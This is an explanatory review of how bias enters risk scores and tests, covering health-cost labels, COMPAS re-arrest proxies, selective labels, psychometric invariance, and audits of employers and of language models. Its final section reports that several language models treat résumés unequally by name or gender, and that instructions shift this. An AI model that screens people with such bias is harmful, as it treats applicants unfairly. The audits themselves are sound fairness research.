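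Hospitals and insurers spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had less inpatient surgery and specialist care but more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues considered other explanations, such as transport, competing demands from work and childcare, discrimination by doctors, and distrust of the health system. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors took up more of the preventive care they were offered than those assigned to white doctors. Whatever the causes, an accurate prediction of cost would understate Black patients' needs.

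To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of automatically identified patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. These widely quoted figures describe automatic identification, not enrolment, in which doctors also had a say. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Random choice among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, so the doctors corrected very little of the bias. If the hospital had enrolled the same number of patients with the worst predicted health, 29.2% of them would have been Black. That figure is probably a better guide than the 46.5% to what a hospital could have achieved, because it relies on predictions rather than on knowing who would turn out to be ill.

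An experiment confirmed that the label was the cause. The researchers trained new models on the same patients and features, changing only the outcome each model predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable cost from emergencies and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions.

The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own data for 3,695,943 patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A trial version with health added to the label reduced the excess to 7,758. The case has since become a standard test for new methods. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses it to study how the choice of features affects which patients a model selects. *Detecting, Characterizing,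 and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* uses it to test a metric called AEquity, which identified the least biased of the three outcomes from a sample of only 1,024 patients.

### Arrest as a proxy for offending

Blood tests exposed the bias in medical costs because they measure illness without relying on what anyone spent. Courts have no comparable check on whether an individual defendant has committed another crime. COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use, defines reoffending as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". This definition leaves out every crime that doesn't lead to an arrest and includes arrests of people who committed no crime.

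Unequal policing can bias re-arrest, as a proxy for reoffending, against one group. Suppose 40% of released defendants in each of two groups commit another crime. If police arrest half of the offenders in one group and three-quarters in the other, the recorded reoffending rates will be 20% and 30%. A model that predicted re-arrest perfectly would reproduce this difference. Guerdan and colleagues recommend this kind of thought experiment, called the *oracle test*, in which one imagines a perfect predictor of the proxy and lists the concerns that would remain.

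They also recommend training a model on one proxy and testing it on others, much as Obermeyer and colleagues compared cost with illness. Here the obvious alternative proxies are not independent. Arrests for violent crime depend on police activity just as other arrests do. Courts also record failures to appear, but missing a hearing is different from committing a crime. Jacobs and Wallach warn that COMPAS scores would probably agree with other scores based on arrests, and that this agreement would give a false sense of security because the scores share the same flaw.

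Selective labels are a further problem. COMPAS data on re-arrest cover only people who had the opportunity to reoffend, but courts use such scores to assess everyone, including defendants they will detain. The data therefore do not show whether detained defendants would have reoffended if released, and they may also be biased about who did reoffend.

### How much damage does each mechanism do?

Researchers can compare mechanisms of bias by damaging data on purpose. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, did this with seven data sets that fairness researchers often use. To create label bias, they changed 0, 20, 80 or 100% of the disadvantaged group's positive labels, such as high income or good credit, to negative. To create under-representation, they removed the same percentages of the group from the training data. They then tested the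 models on unaltered data.

The main measure was the equal opportunity gap, which is the difference between groups in the share of actual positive cases that the model identifies. The gaps are averages over ten runs, in percentage points. The models for the two image collections were neural networks, and the others were logistic regressions, a simple statistical method.

| Data and disadvantaged group | Unaltered | 20% of labels flipped | 80% flipped | 100% flipped | Whole group removed |
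|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), women | 8 | 21 | 52 | 55 | 21 |
| Adult (income), unmarried or divorced people | 36 | 43 | 62 | 63 | 29 |
| COMPAS (reoffending), African-Americans | 17 | 21 | 21 | 15 | 16 |
| Crime (local violent crime), non-white | 33 | 39 | 62 | 67 | 28 |
| Folktables (employment), non-white | 5 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| German (credit), aged 25 or under | 7 | 10 | 22 | 25 | 6 |
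| NIH (chest X-rays), women | 1 | 9 | 40 | 48 | 6 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin conditions), dark skin | 9 | 16 | 21 | 28 | 11 |

Flipping every positive label raised the gap by a statistically significant amount in six of the eight comparisons. Removing the whole group did so in only two, and for marital status it significantly reduced the gap. Removing 20% or 80% of the group usually made almost no difference.

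Ceccon and colleagues write that unfairness grew with label bias in all their experiments, but the COMPAS and Folktables results don't support this. Neither shows a significant increase, and the COMPAS gap was slightly smaller with every label flipped than with none. Their explanation for the difference between data sets is more convincing. In the Adult, Crime and NIH data, the other features predict a person's group almost perfectly, so a model can learn to give low predictions specifically to that group. In COMPAS and Folktables, they predict group much less accurately, so the model lowers its predictions for people in both groups who have similar features. This does harm but widens the gap less. When the researchers removed the features that best predicted group from the Adult data, label bias had less effect on the gap.

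Much of the damage in the table occurs between 20 and 80% mislabelling. A theoretical result in *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) suggests why. Suppose that 90% of the people in a group who meet the right standard for a loan would repay it. If the lender's records mislabel 20% of those repayers as defaulters, 72% of the people who meet the standard are still labelled as repayers, so accepting them all remains the most accurate policy according to the data. Once mislabelling passes about 44%, fewer than half are labelled as repayers, and the policy that best fits the data is to reject the entire group.

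The experiments also combined the mechanisms. In six of the eight comparisons with 20% of labels flipped, the gap was smaller when the disadvantaged group was left out of the training data entirely than when it was included. Ceccon and colleagues conclude that adding members of a group can do harm if their labels are poor. But the difference exceeded its standard deviation only for marital status, so the evidence for the other data sets is weak.

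Their broader conclusion, that researchers have overemphasised under-representation, holds mainly where the same features predict the outcome similarly for both groups, because a model can then learn what it needs from the majority. It would do worse if, for example, a disease looked different in the missing group. The experiments also measure only the bias added to the data. Their "unbiased" test data are random samples of the original data, which include COMPAS arrests, so any label bias already there also affects the results where no bias was added.

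### When a biased decision-maker selects the data

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) shows that, with selective labels, a model trained on the decisions of prejudiced people can reverse their prejudice, contrary to the common view that it must inherit it. In the paper's main example, police officers decide which pedestrians to search for contraband, and a model learns from the results of those searches.

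Officers judge how likely each person is to be carrying contraband, partly from behaviour they don't record. A biased officer also gets an extra benefit, τ, from searching Black pedestrians. If c is the cost of a search and finding contraband is worth 1, the officer searches white pedestrians whose probability of carrying it is at least c, and Black pedestrians whose probability is at least c − τ.

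Suppose the pedestrians on file look identical apart from race. Given their behaviour, their probabilities of carrying contraband are spread evenly between 0 and 40% in both groups, so the true average is 20%. Officers search white pedestrians at 20% or more and Black pedestrians at 10% or more. The result depends on what the model learns to predict:

| What the model predicts | White pedestrians | Black pedestrians |
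|---|---|---|
| Contraband, using only people the police searched | 30% | 25% |
| Whether the police will search the person | 50% | 75% |
| Whether the police will search and find contraband, using everyone | 15% | 18.75% |

In the top row, the model rates Black pedestrians as less risky, although the groups are identical and the officers were biased against them. Rambachan and Roth call this *bias reversal*. Because officers applied a lower bar to Black pedestrians, they searched more people whose behaviour was not suspicious, and a smaller share of the searches found anything. If officers searched every Black pedestrian, the model's prediction would fall to the true average of 20%.

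Records can also misrepresent a group when discrimination produces fewer of them instead of more. Suppose a manager hires white applicants whose chance of doing well is at least 20%, but requires 30% of Black applicants, with the same spread of chances as before. White employees then succeed 30% of the time and Black employees 35%, so a model trained on employees' performance favours Black applicants. Its prediction for them is also further from the true average of 20% than its prediction for white applicants, so discrimination can make a model both more favourable to a group and less accurate about it.

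The other two rows of the table follow the pattern of "bias in, bias out". In those rows the officers' bias changes the label, whereas in the top row it changes only who is in the data. Arrest records resemble the bottom row whenever analysts assume that anyone the police did not arrest did not offend. Bias reversal therefore offers little reassurance about risk scores based on arrests.

Rambachan and Roth tested the theory with records of more than 4 million stops and 350,000 searches from New York's stop-and-frisk programme between 2008 and 2013. Starting with people whom the police had searched, they created data sets with varying amounts of bias by treating some of the lower-risk searches as if they had never happened. They excluded the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the final models. As the bias against African Americans increased, the model trained on search results placed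 fewer of them in the riskier half, while the models that predicted searches, or searches that found contraband, placed more of them there.

Reversal requires that outcomes exist only for selected people, that the decision-maker applies a different standard to each group, and that the decision-maker uses information missing from the file. If police relied only on the file, people with the same file would be equally likely to carry contraband whether or not they were searched, and the selection would not distort the predictions. The recorded outcomes must also be accurate, which they would not be if officers planted evidence on Black pedestrians or ignored what they found on white ones. The theory also assumes that the model's inputs include race or other features from which it can be inferred. If they don't, the effect on the gap between groups may go in either direction.

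### Testing without a measure of the construct

When no second measure of the construct exists, researchers can still check whether a model predicts something it shouldn't. Coston's 2026 method is a statistical test of discriminant validity. An analyst names one or more acceptable outcomes, such as grades, and an unacceptable one, such as race. The test rescales the model's scores separately to best predict each outcome, then measures the errors. The model passes if the errors are reliably larger for the unacceptable outcome.

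Coston applied the test to a model that used law school applicants' test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether their first-year grades would be above the median. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed when gender was compared with these three outcomes. Gender was the worst predicted of the four for 45.7% of students and the best predicted for only 2.4%. The model did not pass for race, which was predicted better than all three acceptable outcomes for 91% of students. A version designed to hide race from its predictions did not pass either.

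The race result is less informative than it looks, because 93% of the students in the data were white. Coston rescales the scores to remove the effect of such differences in frequency, but this only partly works. After rescaling, a score with no information about race would give everyone a 93% chance of being white, and its average error would be about 0.25 on the logarithmic scale Coston uses. An equally uninformative score for above-median first-year grades, which half the students have by definition, would have an error of 0.69. A score with no information about either would therefore seem to predict race better than it predicts grades.

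A measure unaffected by how common each outcome is gives better support for the concern that the original model follows race more closely than success. If one white student and one nonwhite student are picked at random, the model gives the white student the higher score 89% of the time. It scores a student who passed the bar above one who didn't 76% of the time, and a student with above-median first-year grades above one without them 63% of the time. The version designed to hide race is harder to judge, since its scores correlated only weakly with race (0.10) and somewhat more strongly with first-year grades (0.16).

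Coston also tested COMPAS scores, with re-arrest as the acceptable outcome. The scores did not pass the test for age (under 25) and narrowly missed passing for race, where the p-value was 0.0255 and the threshold was 0.025. Coston treats a failure to pass as inconclusive, because the sample may be too small to show a difference. Passing would not validate re-arrest as a proxy for offending either, because a score could predict re-arrest much better than it predicts race even if re-arrest were a poor and biased proxy.

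*Sensitivity analysis* calculates how wrong a record would have to be to overturn a finding. For example, two groups might each have 100 defendants whom the police did not re-arrest. If a risk score had labelled 30 of them high-risk in one group and 20 in the other, the false positive rates would seem to be 30% and 20%. But if 13 people in the first group had reoffended without getting caught, and the score had labelled all 13 high-risk, then only 17 of the remaining 87 would be false positives, or 19.5%. The first group's apparent disadvantage would disappear, provided the other group's record was correct. An auditor can then consider whether 13 undetected offenders in 100 is plausible, and whether the score could have labelled all of them high-risk.

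Fawkes and colleagues automated this kind of calculation. The only data their program needs are each person's group, recorded outcome and prediction. The user sets a limit on the share of records that may be wrong and adds any assumptions about how the errors arise, and the program finds the highest and lowest possible values of a fairness measure. It can also handle outcomes that are recorded only for selected people, and policies such as interest rates that affect the outcome. Across 14 data sets, they found that small errors could make many fairness findings meaningless. In the Adult data, a model designed to satisfy equalised odds could be as unfair as the measure allows if 5% of the labels were wrong and 5% of the population were missing.

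Demographic parity was the most robust measure, as one would expect, because it does not use the label. Measures of predictive parity were the least robust.

These limits are worst cases and don't show how much bias a record actually contains. They also depend heavily on the user's assumptions. Fawkes and colleagues reproduced an earlier analysis of COMPAS by Fogliato and colleagues, which assumed that everyone recorded as reoffending had really done so. They then assumed as well that, among people who truly reoffended, the chance of going unrecorded doesn't depend on their other characteristics. With the same data, the range of possible false negative rates shrank to a single value. The added assumption would be false if police patrolled some neighbourhoods more heavily than others. Fawkes and colleagues therefore advise analysts to start with as few assumptions as possible, so that they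 can see which later ones most affect the result.

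## If a test measures every group in the same way, does selection treat the groups equally?

A test can measure everyone in the same way and still lead to more mistakes about one group than another. This happens when the groups differ on average in what the test measures and the scores contain random error, as all real test scores do. Specialists in psychometrics, the design and study of psychological tests, worked this out by separating bias in a score from bias in its use. In the 1970s they proved that several plausible definitions of fair selection contradict one another. Similar results became well known in machine learning only around 2017.

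### Two definitions of an unbiased test

A test has *measurement invariance* if people with the same value of the construct have the same distribution of scores, whatever their group:

p(X | θ, G) = p(X | θ)

Here X is the score, θ is the construct and G is the group. Under measurement invariance, a researcher who already knew someone's θ could not forecast their score any better by learning their group. Luck can still affect scores, as long as it affects equally able people in both groups the same way. The test in the under-recording case lacks measurement invariance because it scores every member of group B half a point too low.

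Researchers usually check only that equally able people from different groups have the same average score, a condition called scalar invariance. Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, notes that one group's scores may still contain more random error, which affects its members' chances of admission.

A question shows *differential item functioning*, or DIF, if it is harder for one group than for equally able members of another. Test makers look for DIF by comparing people with the same total score. *Unfair Treatment vs. Confirmation Bias* (Dorans, 2010) describes how the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which develops the SAT, does this. Analysts find the share of white students at each total score who answered a question correctly. They use those shares to predict how many African American students with the same totals will answer it correctly, then compare the prediction with the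 actual number.

This method cannot detect a penalty that is the same on every question. If all the questions are harder for group B, B's total scores fall too, so the analysts compare members of B with less able members of A. Each question then seems to work equally well for both groups.

T. A. Cleary proposed a different definition in 1968, in a study of Black and white students' grades at integrated colleges. By this definition, a test is unbiased if people with the same score go on to do equally well on average:

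E(Y | X, G) = E(Y | X)

Y is a later outcome, such as college grades, and E stands for its average. If a group earns lower grades than its scores predict, the test *overpredicts* that group's performance. Cleary's definition entered the professional standards for testing. According to *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* (Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts, 2008), many psychologists seem to have assumed that the definition was much the same as measurement invariance.

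### The dispute over SAT verbal questions

In 2003, Roy Freedle of ETS claimed that easy verbal questions on the SAT favoured white students over African American students with the same total scores, while hard questions did the opposite. As Inside Higher Ed reported, Freedle thought white students absorbed the everyday expressions in easy questions from the people around them, whereas students of all backgrounds had to learn the harder words. He proposed giving colleges a second score for minority students, based only on the harder half of the verbal test. He estimated that this would raise some students' scores by 200 to 300 points and reduce the average gap with white students by a third.

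Dorans, who works at ETS, found that Freedle had left out students who did not answer a question. Suppose 40% of each of two groups answer a late question correctly, but half of one group never gets to it. Counting only the students who answered raises that group's success rate to 80%, so the question appears to favour it. Freedle's data also came from before ETS began reviewing all its questions for bias. Dorans and Zeller (2004) did their own analysis of those old tests in *Examining Freedle's Claims About Bias and His Proposed Solution* and got results inconsistent with Freedle's.

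Other critics pointed to guessing. A lucky guess is equally likely in every group, so guessing can make a lower-scoring group look relatively strong on hard questions. *The interaction of ability differences and guessing when modeling DIF* (2015) shows that one common statistical model can produce Freedle's pattern from unbiased questions if students guess and the groups differ greatly in ability.

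In *Unfair Treatment*, Santelices and Wilson (2010) repeated the study with newer tests and corrected methods. They found the same pattern in verbal questions for African American students, but not in mathematics or for Latino students. This is the SAT research that Friedler and colleagues cite.

The effect seems too small to support a strong claim of bias. Dorans pointed out that the same 78 questions from 1999 had given both the strongest and the weakest correlation between a question's easiness and its DIF, −0.41 in one sample of Californian students and −0.14 in another. He then analysed nationwide data on 227,931 white and 28,753 African American students who took that test. On average, white students answered 62% of the questions correctly and African American students 49%, as the method predicted. On every question, the percentage of African American students who answered correctly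 was within 9 points of the prediction. The correlation between easiness and DIF was −0.18 for this test and −0.02 for the 1994 test.

The method compares students with equal total scores, so an advantage on some questions has to offset a disadvantage on others. The agreement between the two 49% figures is therefore not evidence that the total score is fair, and Freedle's pattern would not show that it is unfair. Santelices and Wilson (2015) tested Freedle's proposed score on Californian students in *The Revised SAT Score and Its Potential Benefits* and found that it did not do significantly better than the ordinary score at admitting minority students or predicting their grades.

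### Why an unbiased test can fail the prediction check

The psychometrician Roger Millsap showed in 1997 that if groups differ on the construct, a test generally cannot have both measurement invariance and equal prediction. Exceptions, such as a test with no random error, are rare in practice.

The lower-mean case, where average potential is 0 in A and −0.5 in B, shows why. Suppose the test now adds random error to everyone's score, with a standard deviation of 0.5 compared with 1 for potential. It still has measurement invariance. Its reliability, which here means the share of the variation in each group's scores that comes from potential, is 1 ÷ 1.25, or 0.8. Some high scorers are very able and others were lucky, so the best estimate of a person's potential lies between their score and their group's mean:

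expected potential = reliability × score + (1 − reliability) × group mean

At a score of 1, the expected potential is 0.8 in A and 0.7 in B. If grades depend on potential in the same way for everyone, students from B will earn lower grades than students from A with the same scores. By Cleary's definition, the test is biased in favour of B.

The college could make the test pass the prediction check by subtracting 0.125 points from the score of every member of B. Someone from B who then scores 1 would have scored 1.125 before, so their expected potential is 0.8, the same as for someone from A who scores 1. The test would pass the check only because it is biased against B.

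Evidence from grades is therefore less conclusive than it looks. If the students from less advantaged high schools in Friedman and colleagues' study were less well prepared on average, students with equal scores would also get equal grades if the test had some random error and a slight bias against the less advantaged group. The hidden bias would be small for a reliable test, about 0.06 points with a reliability of 0.9 and the same half-point gap between groups.

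Sočan also finds that random error usually has a modest effect. If a test is equally reliable in both groups, with a reliability from 0.7 to 0.9, and the gap between the groups is at most half a standard deviation, people from different groups with the same score differ in expected ability by less than 0.2 standard deviations. Unequal reliability increases this difference at extreme scores. On a resilience questionnaire scored from 0 to 40, the difference between people with more and less education exceeded 0.2 standard deviations only at scores of 12 or below.

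Borsboom and colleagues argue that psychologists should define bias as a lack of measurement invariance. Under Cleary's definition, an intelligence test could count as unbiased even if equally intelligent people from different ethnic groups got different average scores. A designer could make a test pass by adding questions that are unfairly hard for the lower-scoring group. Whether a test passes also depends on which outcome a researcher chooses and when they measure it.

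A test can appear to favour one group when we predict grades from test scores, and the other when we predict test scores from grades. Suppose grades in the example are on the same scale as potential and contain as much random error as the test. Among students who score 1 on the test, those from B have an average grade of 0.7 and those from A have 0.8, which suggests that the test favours B. But among students with a grade of 1, those from B have an average test score of 0.7 and those from A have 0.8, which suggests that the test favours A.

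### What prediction studies have found

The prediction check still has advantages for a college that uses a test to forecast grades, because the college has records of grades but not of potential. Dorans argues that questions about access to higher education are about how scores are used, which an analysis of DIF cannot address. Many studies have found that the SAT overpredicts the college grades of African American and Hispanic students and underpredicts women's. High school grades overpredict African American students' college grades even more than the SAT does, so replacing test scores with school grades would not remove the overprediction for these students.

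Random error alone would cause some overprediction for any group with a lower average. Researchers have also suggested that students from different groups have different experiences at college, or differ in ways that neither test scores nor school grades measure.

Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues (2019), in *High-Stakes Testing Case Study*, tested measurement and prediction on the same data, which researchers had rarely done. They used figures from the College Board, which owns the SAT, on students who entered 176 colleges between 2006 and 2008. Their model treats the reading, writing and mathematics sections as measures of a single ability and assumes that the reading section measures it the same way for every group. Under that assumption, the writing section showed almost no bias. In mathematics, Black students scored on average 0.35 standard deviations lower than white students with the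 same ability, and Hispanic students 0.19 lower.

Earlier studies had found no differential item functioning (DIF) in mathematics, but they compared students with the same total mathematics score, so they could not have detected a difference that affected every question equally. Culpepper and colleagues compared mathematics with the other sections. Their result may mean that the mathematics section is biased, but they could have obtained the same result if Black students were less well prepared in mathematics than in reading, perhaps because of their schools.

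The model also corrects the predictions of college grades for measurement problems. This reduced the average overprediction only from 0.19 to 0.17 grade points for Black students and from 0.10 to 0.09 for Hispanic students. Students whose ability a test understates should earn better grades than it predicts, so the bias in mathematics should reduce the overprediction, although Culpepper and colleagues suggest that the bias may partly explain it. Correcting for such a bias therefore increases the overprediction, which may partly cancel the reduction from correcting for random error. If the model is right, most of the overprediction has some cause other than measurement problems.

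### Selecting people with an unbiased test

Colleges also have to turn scores into decisions, some of which will be wrong. Borsboom and colleagues compare groups on four rates:

- Sensitivity: the share of suitable people who get in.
- Specificity: the share of unsuitable people who do not.
- Positive predictive value: the share of accepted people who are suitable.
- Negative predictive value: the share of rejected people who are unsuitable.

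A procedure has *selection invariance* if all four are the same in every group. Equal opportunity requires only equal sensitivity, and equalised odds requires equal specificity as well. When Borsboom and his co-authors asked colleagues, several thought that measurement invariance would guarantee selection invariance.

Selection can treat groups unequally even when a test measures them in the same way. The proof assumes a single construct that is normally distributed in each group, with the same spread but different means. Scores are a linear function of the construct plus normally distributed random error, which has the same spread at every level of the construct. The test has measurement invariance, so this relation is the same in each group, and the institution uses one cutoff for everyone. Under these assumptions, the group with the higher mean always has higher sensitivity and positive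 predictive value, while the group with the lower mean has higher specificity and negative predictive value.

These are the rates for the lower-mean case with random error added, if suitable applicants are those with a potential above 1 and the college admits everyone who scores above 1:

| Rate | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 78% | 75% |
| Specificity | 93% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 67% | 56% |
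| Negative predictive value | 96% | 98% |

With 10,000 applicants from each group, the college wrongly rejects 345 of the 1,587 suitable applicants from A and 165 of the 668 from B. A suitable applicant from B is therefore more likely to be rejected, even though the college wrongly rejects fewer people from B.

### Why equal treatment at each level gives unequal totals

The result is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every subgroup changes in the combined data. Borsboom and colleagues illustrate the paradox with 50 women and 50 men looking for work. The police hire 80% of applicants of either sex, and the fire department hires 30%. If 40 of the women and 10 of the men apply to the police, and the rest to the fire department, 35 women and 20 men find jobs. Neither department favours women, but more women than men apply to the police, where jobs are easier to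 get.

With a test, levels of ability take the place of the departments. In another of their examples, everyone has an ability of either 1 or 2, and anyone above 0 is suitable. The test adds random error with a standard deviation of 1, and the institution rejects scores below 0. It therefore wrongly rejects 16% of people with an ability of 1 and 2% of people with an ability of 2, whichever group they belong to. In the lower-scoring group, 80% of people have an ability of 1 and 20% have an ability of 2. In the higher-scoring group, the shares are the other way round. The overall rates of false rejection are:

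- Lower-scoring group: 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.13
- Higher-scoring group: 0.2 × 0.16 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.05

On average, suitable people in the lower-scoring group are closer to the cutoff than suitable people in the higher-scoring group, so a little bad luck is more likely to fail them. Unsuitable people in the higher-scoring group are also closer to the cutoff than those in the lower-scoring group, so a larger share of them pass by luck, which lowers that group's specificity.

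To estimate the size of the effect, Borsboom and colleagues simulated two equally large groups whose means were one standard deviation apart, and selected the top 5% or 25% overall. They varied the test's reliability from 0.7 to 1. Sensitivity consistently differed between the groups by 5 to 10 percentage points, except when reliability was close to perfect. The difference in positive predictive value grew as reliability fell, to as much as 20 points. Differences in specificity and negative predictive value were smaller, and became serious only when the institution selected 25%.

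The SAT's reliability is often above 0.9 in the general population, which would keep these differences small. But people tend to apply to colleges that suit their scores, so applicants to any one college are more alike than people in the general population, and the test is less reliable at telling them apart. Borsboom and colleagues suggest giving extra questions to anyone who scores near the cutoff, which would reduce the differences without treating the groups differently.

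Romeijn and a new co-author, Heesen, corrected part of the 2008 paper in *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited* (2022). They found that, for groups with unequal spreads, the earlier paper had reversed the inequalities for specificity and negative predictive value. It had also missed that the result depends on how far each group's mean is from the cutoff, measured in that group's own standard deviations. Suppose group H is better placed than group L on this scale. If H also has the wider spread, it has higher sensitivity and positive predictive value. If L has the wider spread, L has higher specificity and negative predictive value. Selection invariance fails in both cases.

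The result for groups with equal spreads still holds, and Heesen and Romeijn prove a more general version. Scores need not rise linearly with the construct, as long as abler people have a better chance of acceptance and equally able people have the same chance. The proof also covers a broad family of distributions of the construct, not only the normal, although the groups' sensitivities can be equal if the distribution has an exponential upper tail.

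Heesen and Romeijn also compare the result with theorems about machine learning that Kleinberg and colleagues and Chouldechova published in 2017. Those theorems show that if two groups contain different shares of suitable people, a procedure with equal sensitivity and specificity for both groups must have unequal predictive values. The psychometric result instead assumes equal treatment at every level of ability, and under that assumption sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values generally differ between the groups.

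### What unequal error rates can show

Unequal error rates do not by themselves show that a measure or a decision rule is biased. Suppose a risk score measures two groups of defendants in the same way, and a court applies one cutoff to both. If one group has a higher average risk, more of its harmless members will be near the cutoff, so it will have a higher false positive rate. If the groups differ only in average risk, their error rates can be equal only if the measure or the cutoff treats them differently, so equal error rates do not prove fairness either.

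The size and direction of the differences are more informative. Under-recording and a lower mean both reduce B's sensitivity, but under-recording raises its positive predictive value, while a lower mean reduces it. When the same random error is added to the under-recording case, B's sensitivity is 49%, compared with 75% in the lower-mean case. Its positive predictive value is 86%, compared with 67% in A, because members of B need more potential to reach the cutoff. In the lower-mean case, it was 56%.

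An auditor can use this difference only with a sound measure of who is suitable, and recorded re-arrests, for example, may not be one. The defence that unequal error rates come from an unbiased test also holds only if the groups really differ in the construct, and Borsboom and colleagues accept that in a given case they may not. A gap in test scores alone cannot establish that they do.

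## How can discrimination by a decision rule be detected?

An unbiased test with a single cutoff can produce unequal error rates, so detecting direct discrimination requires testing the decision rule itself. The simplest way is to give a decision-maker the same record twice and change only the signal of the person's group. *Audit studies* do this with real decisions. In early ones, researchers sent pairs of people to ask about homes or jobs. Most are now *correspondence studies*, in which researchers send employers fictitious applications with randomly assigned names.

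### Matched applications to employers

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American companies. They chose up to 125 jobs at each company, all in different counties. For each job, they sent four applications with distinctively Black names and four with distinctively white names. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. A Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, or 9% of the contact rate for Black applicants.

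The gap varied widely around that average, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points across companies. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that should wrongly include about one. Men and women had almost equal contact rates overall, but the gender gap varied even more between companies, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. Some companies favoured men and others favoured women, so an auditor who looked only at the average would have missed both kinds of discrimination.

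Showing that one particular employer discriminates is much harder. In *Audits as Evidence*, Kline and Walters (2019) consider an employer that receives two applications with white names and two with Black names, and calls back only the two white applicants. If the employer ignored race, both callbacks would go to the white applicants one time in six. In a 2004 experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, both went to the white applicants in 34% of the cases with two callbacks. Kline and Walters estimate that at most 56% of the employers that made two callbacks did not discriminate. The chance that an employer with this pattern treats the races equally is therefore at most 0.56 × (1/6) ÷ 0.34, or about 27%.

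That is suspicious but far from proof. Kline and Walters calculate that with ten applications per job, a regulator could identify 7–10% of discriminating employers while wrongly accusing fewer than 0.2% of the others. An employer may also discriminate without the experiment showing it, for example if it would have rejected all of the fictitious applicants anyway.

The amount of discrimination may also depend on how much judgement a job's selection process involves. In *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) analysed 36,880 applications from fictitious new graduates, which they had sent to 9,220 American job adverts in 2016 and 2017. Black men's callback rate was 5.1 percentage points lower than white men's in management jobs and 1.7 points lower in office and administrative jobs.

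The researchers also randomly gave some applicants stronger credentials. In jobs where employers can rely more on what they can verify, a sales internship narrowed the gap between white men and everyone else by 4.1 points, and programming and data-analysis skills together narrowed it by 3.7. The whole gap in those jobs was only about two points, so the estimates are too imprecise to take at face value. Neither credential narrowed the gap in jobs that rely more on judgement. The study randomised names and credentials but not jobs, and the two kinds of job may differ in other ways, such as pay. It also used only two names for each combination of race and sex, so some of the gaps may reflect reactions to those particular names.

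Correspondence studies cover only one stage of hiring. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) cites a review by Quillian and colleagues of more than 100 audits of racial discrimination in employment. Only 13 of those audits followed applicants as far as a job offer, and they showed substantial further discrimination after the callback. Fictitious applicants also cannot compete for jobs that employers fill through personal contacts. An iterated audit can follow how one rejection affects later ones, but only if researchers can observe the decisions.

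### Name swaps with language models

Some employers now screen applicants with large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and can answer questions about a résumé. These models are easier to audit than people because a researcher can submit thousands of résumés and then resubmit each one under a different name.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested how 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026 decide whether to give applicants a telephone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the applicant's name. The oldest, GPT-3.5-turbo, accepted applicants with white names 2.12 points more often than those with Black names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, although two of these results could be due to chance given the number of models tested. The other four, including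 GPT-5.4-mini, showed no significant gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while most of the later models favoured women.

Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models. The evidence about later models is strong, but the study includes only one model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, also found that models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates. They suspect the cause is the later stage of training in which developers try to correct biases, but did not establish this.

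Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found almost no discrimination in five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra. They put 40 names on 12 basic profiles in each of three fields: hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated each profile from 1 to 5, made a yes/no decision about it and ranked it against others. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher than white applicants', which is a very small difference but might be real. To check that their method could detect bias, they planted artificial gaps in the triage rankings. They measured a gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably tell gaps of 0.10 or less from zero.

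Two other audits found larger or different effects. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) saw little bias when they gave models a simple hiring task and told them not to discriminate. When they added a description of Meta and its culture, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6–9 points. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions. All five gave the male versions salaries that were 1–3% higher on average.

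### Why the model audits disagree

Some of these conflicts may come from sample sizes. Gao and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-397B favoured Black names by 1.04 points. Vohra and Ravikiran tested the same model and reported no significant gap, but they averaged results across five models and used far fewer profiles. A gap of one point in one model and none in the other four would average 0.2 points, which is within their margin of error.

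The instructions given to a model also affect whether an audit finds a gap. Karvonen and Marks removed the gap that Meta's description had introduced by asking the models to reason before they answered, but it returned when they told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An audit with one set of instructions therefore reveals little about how a model will behave with another.

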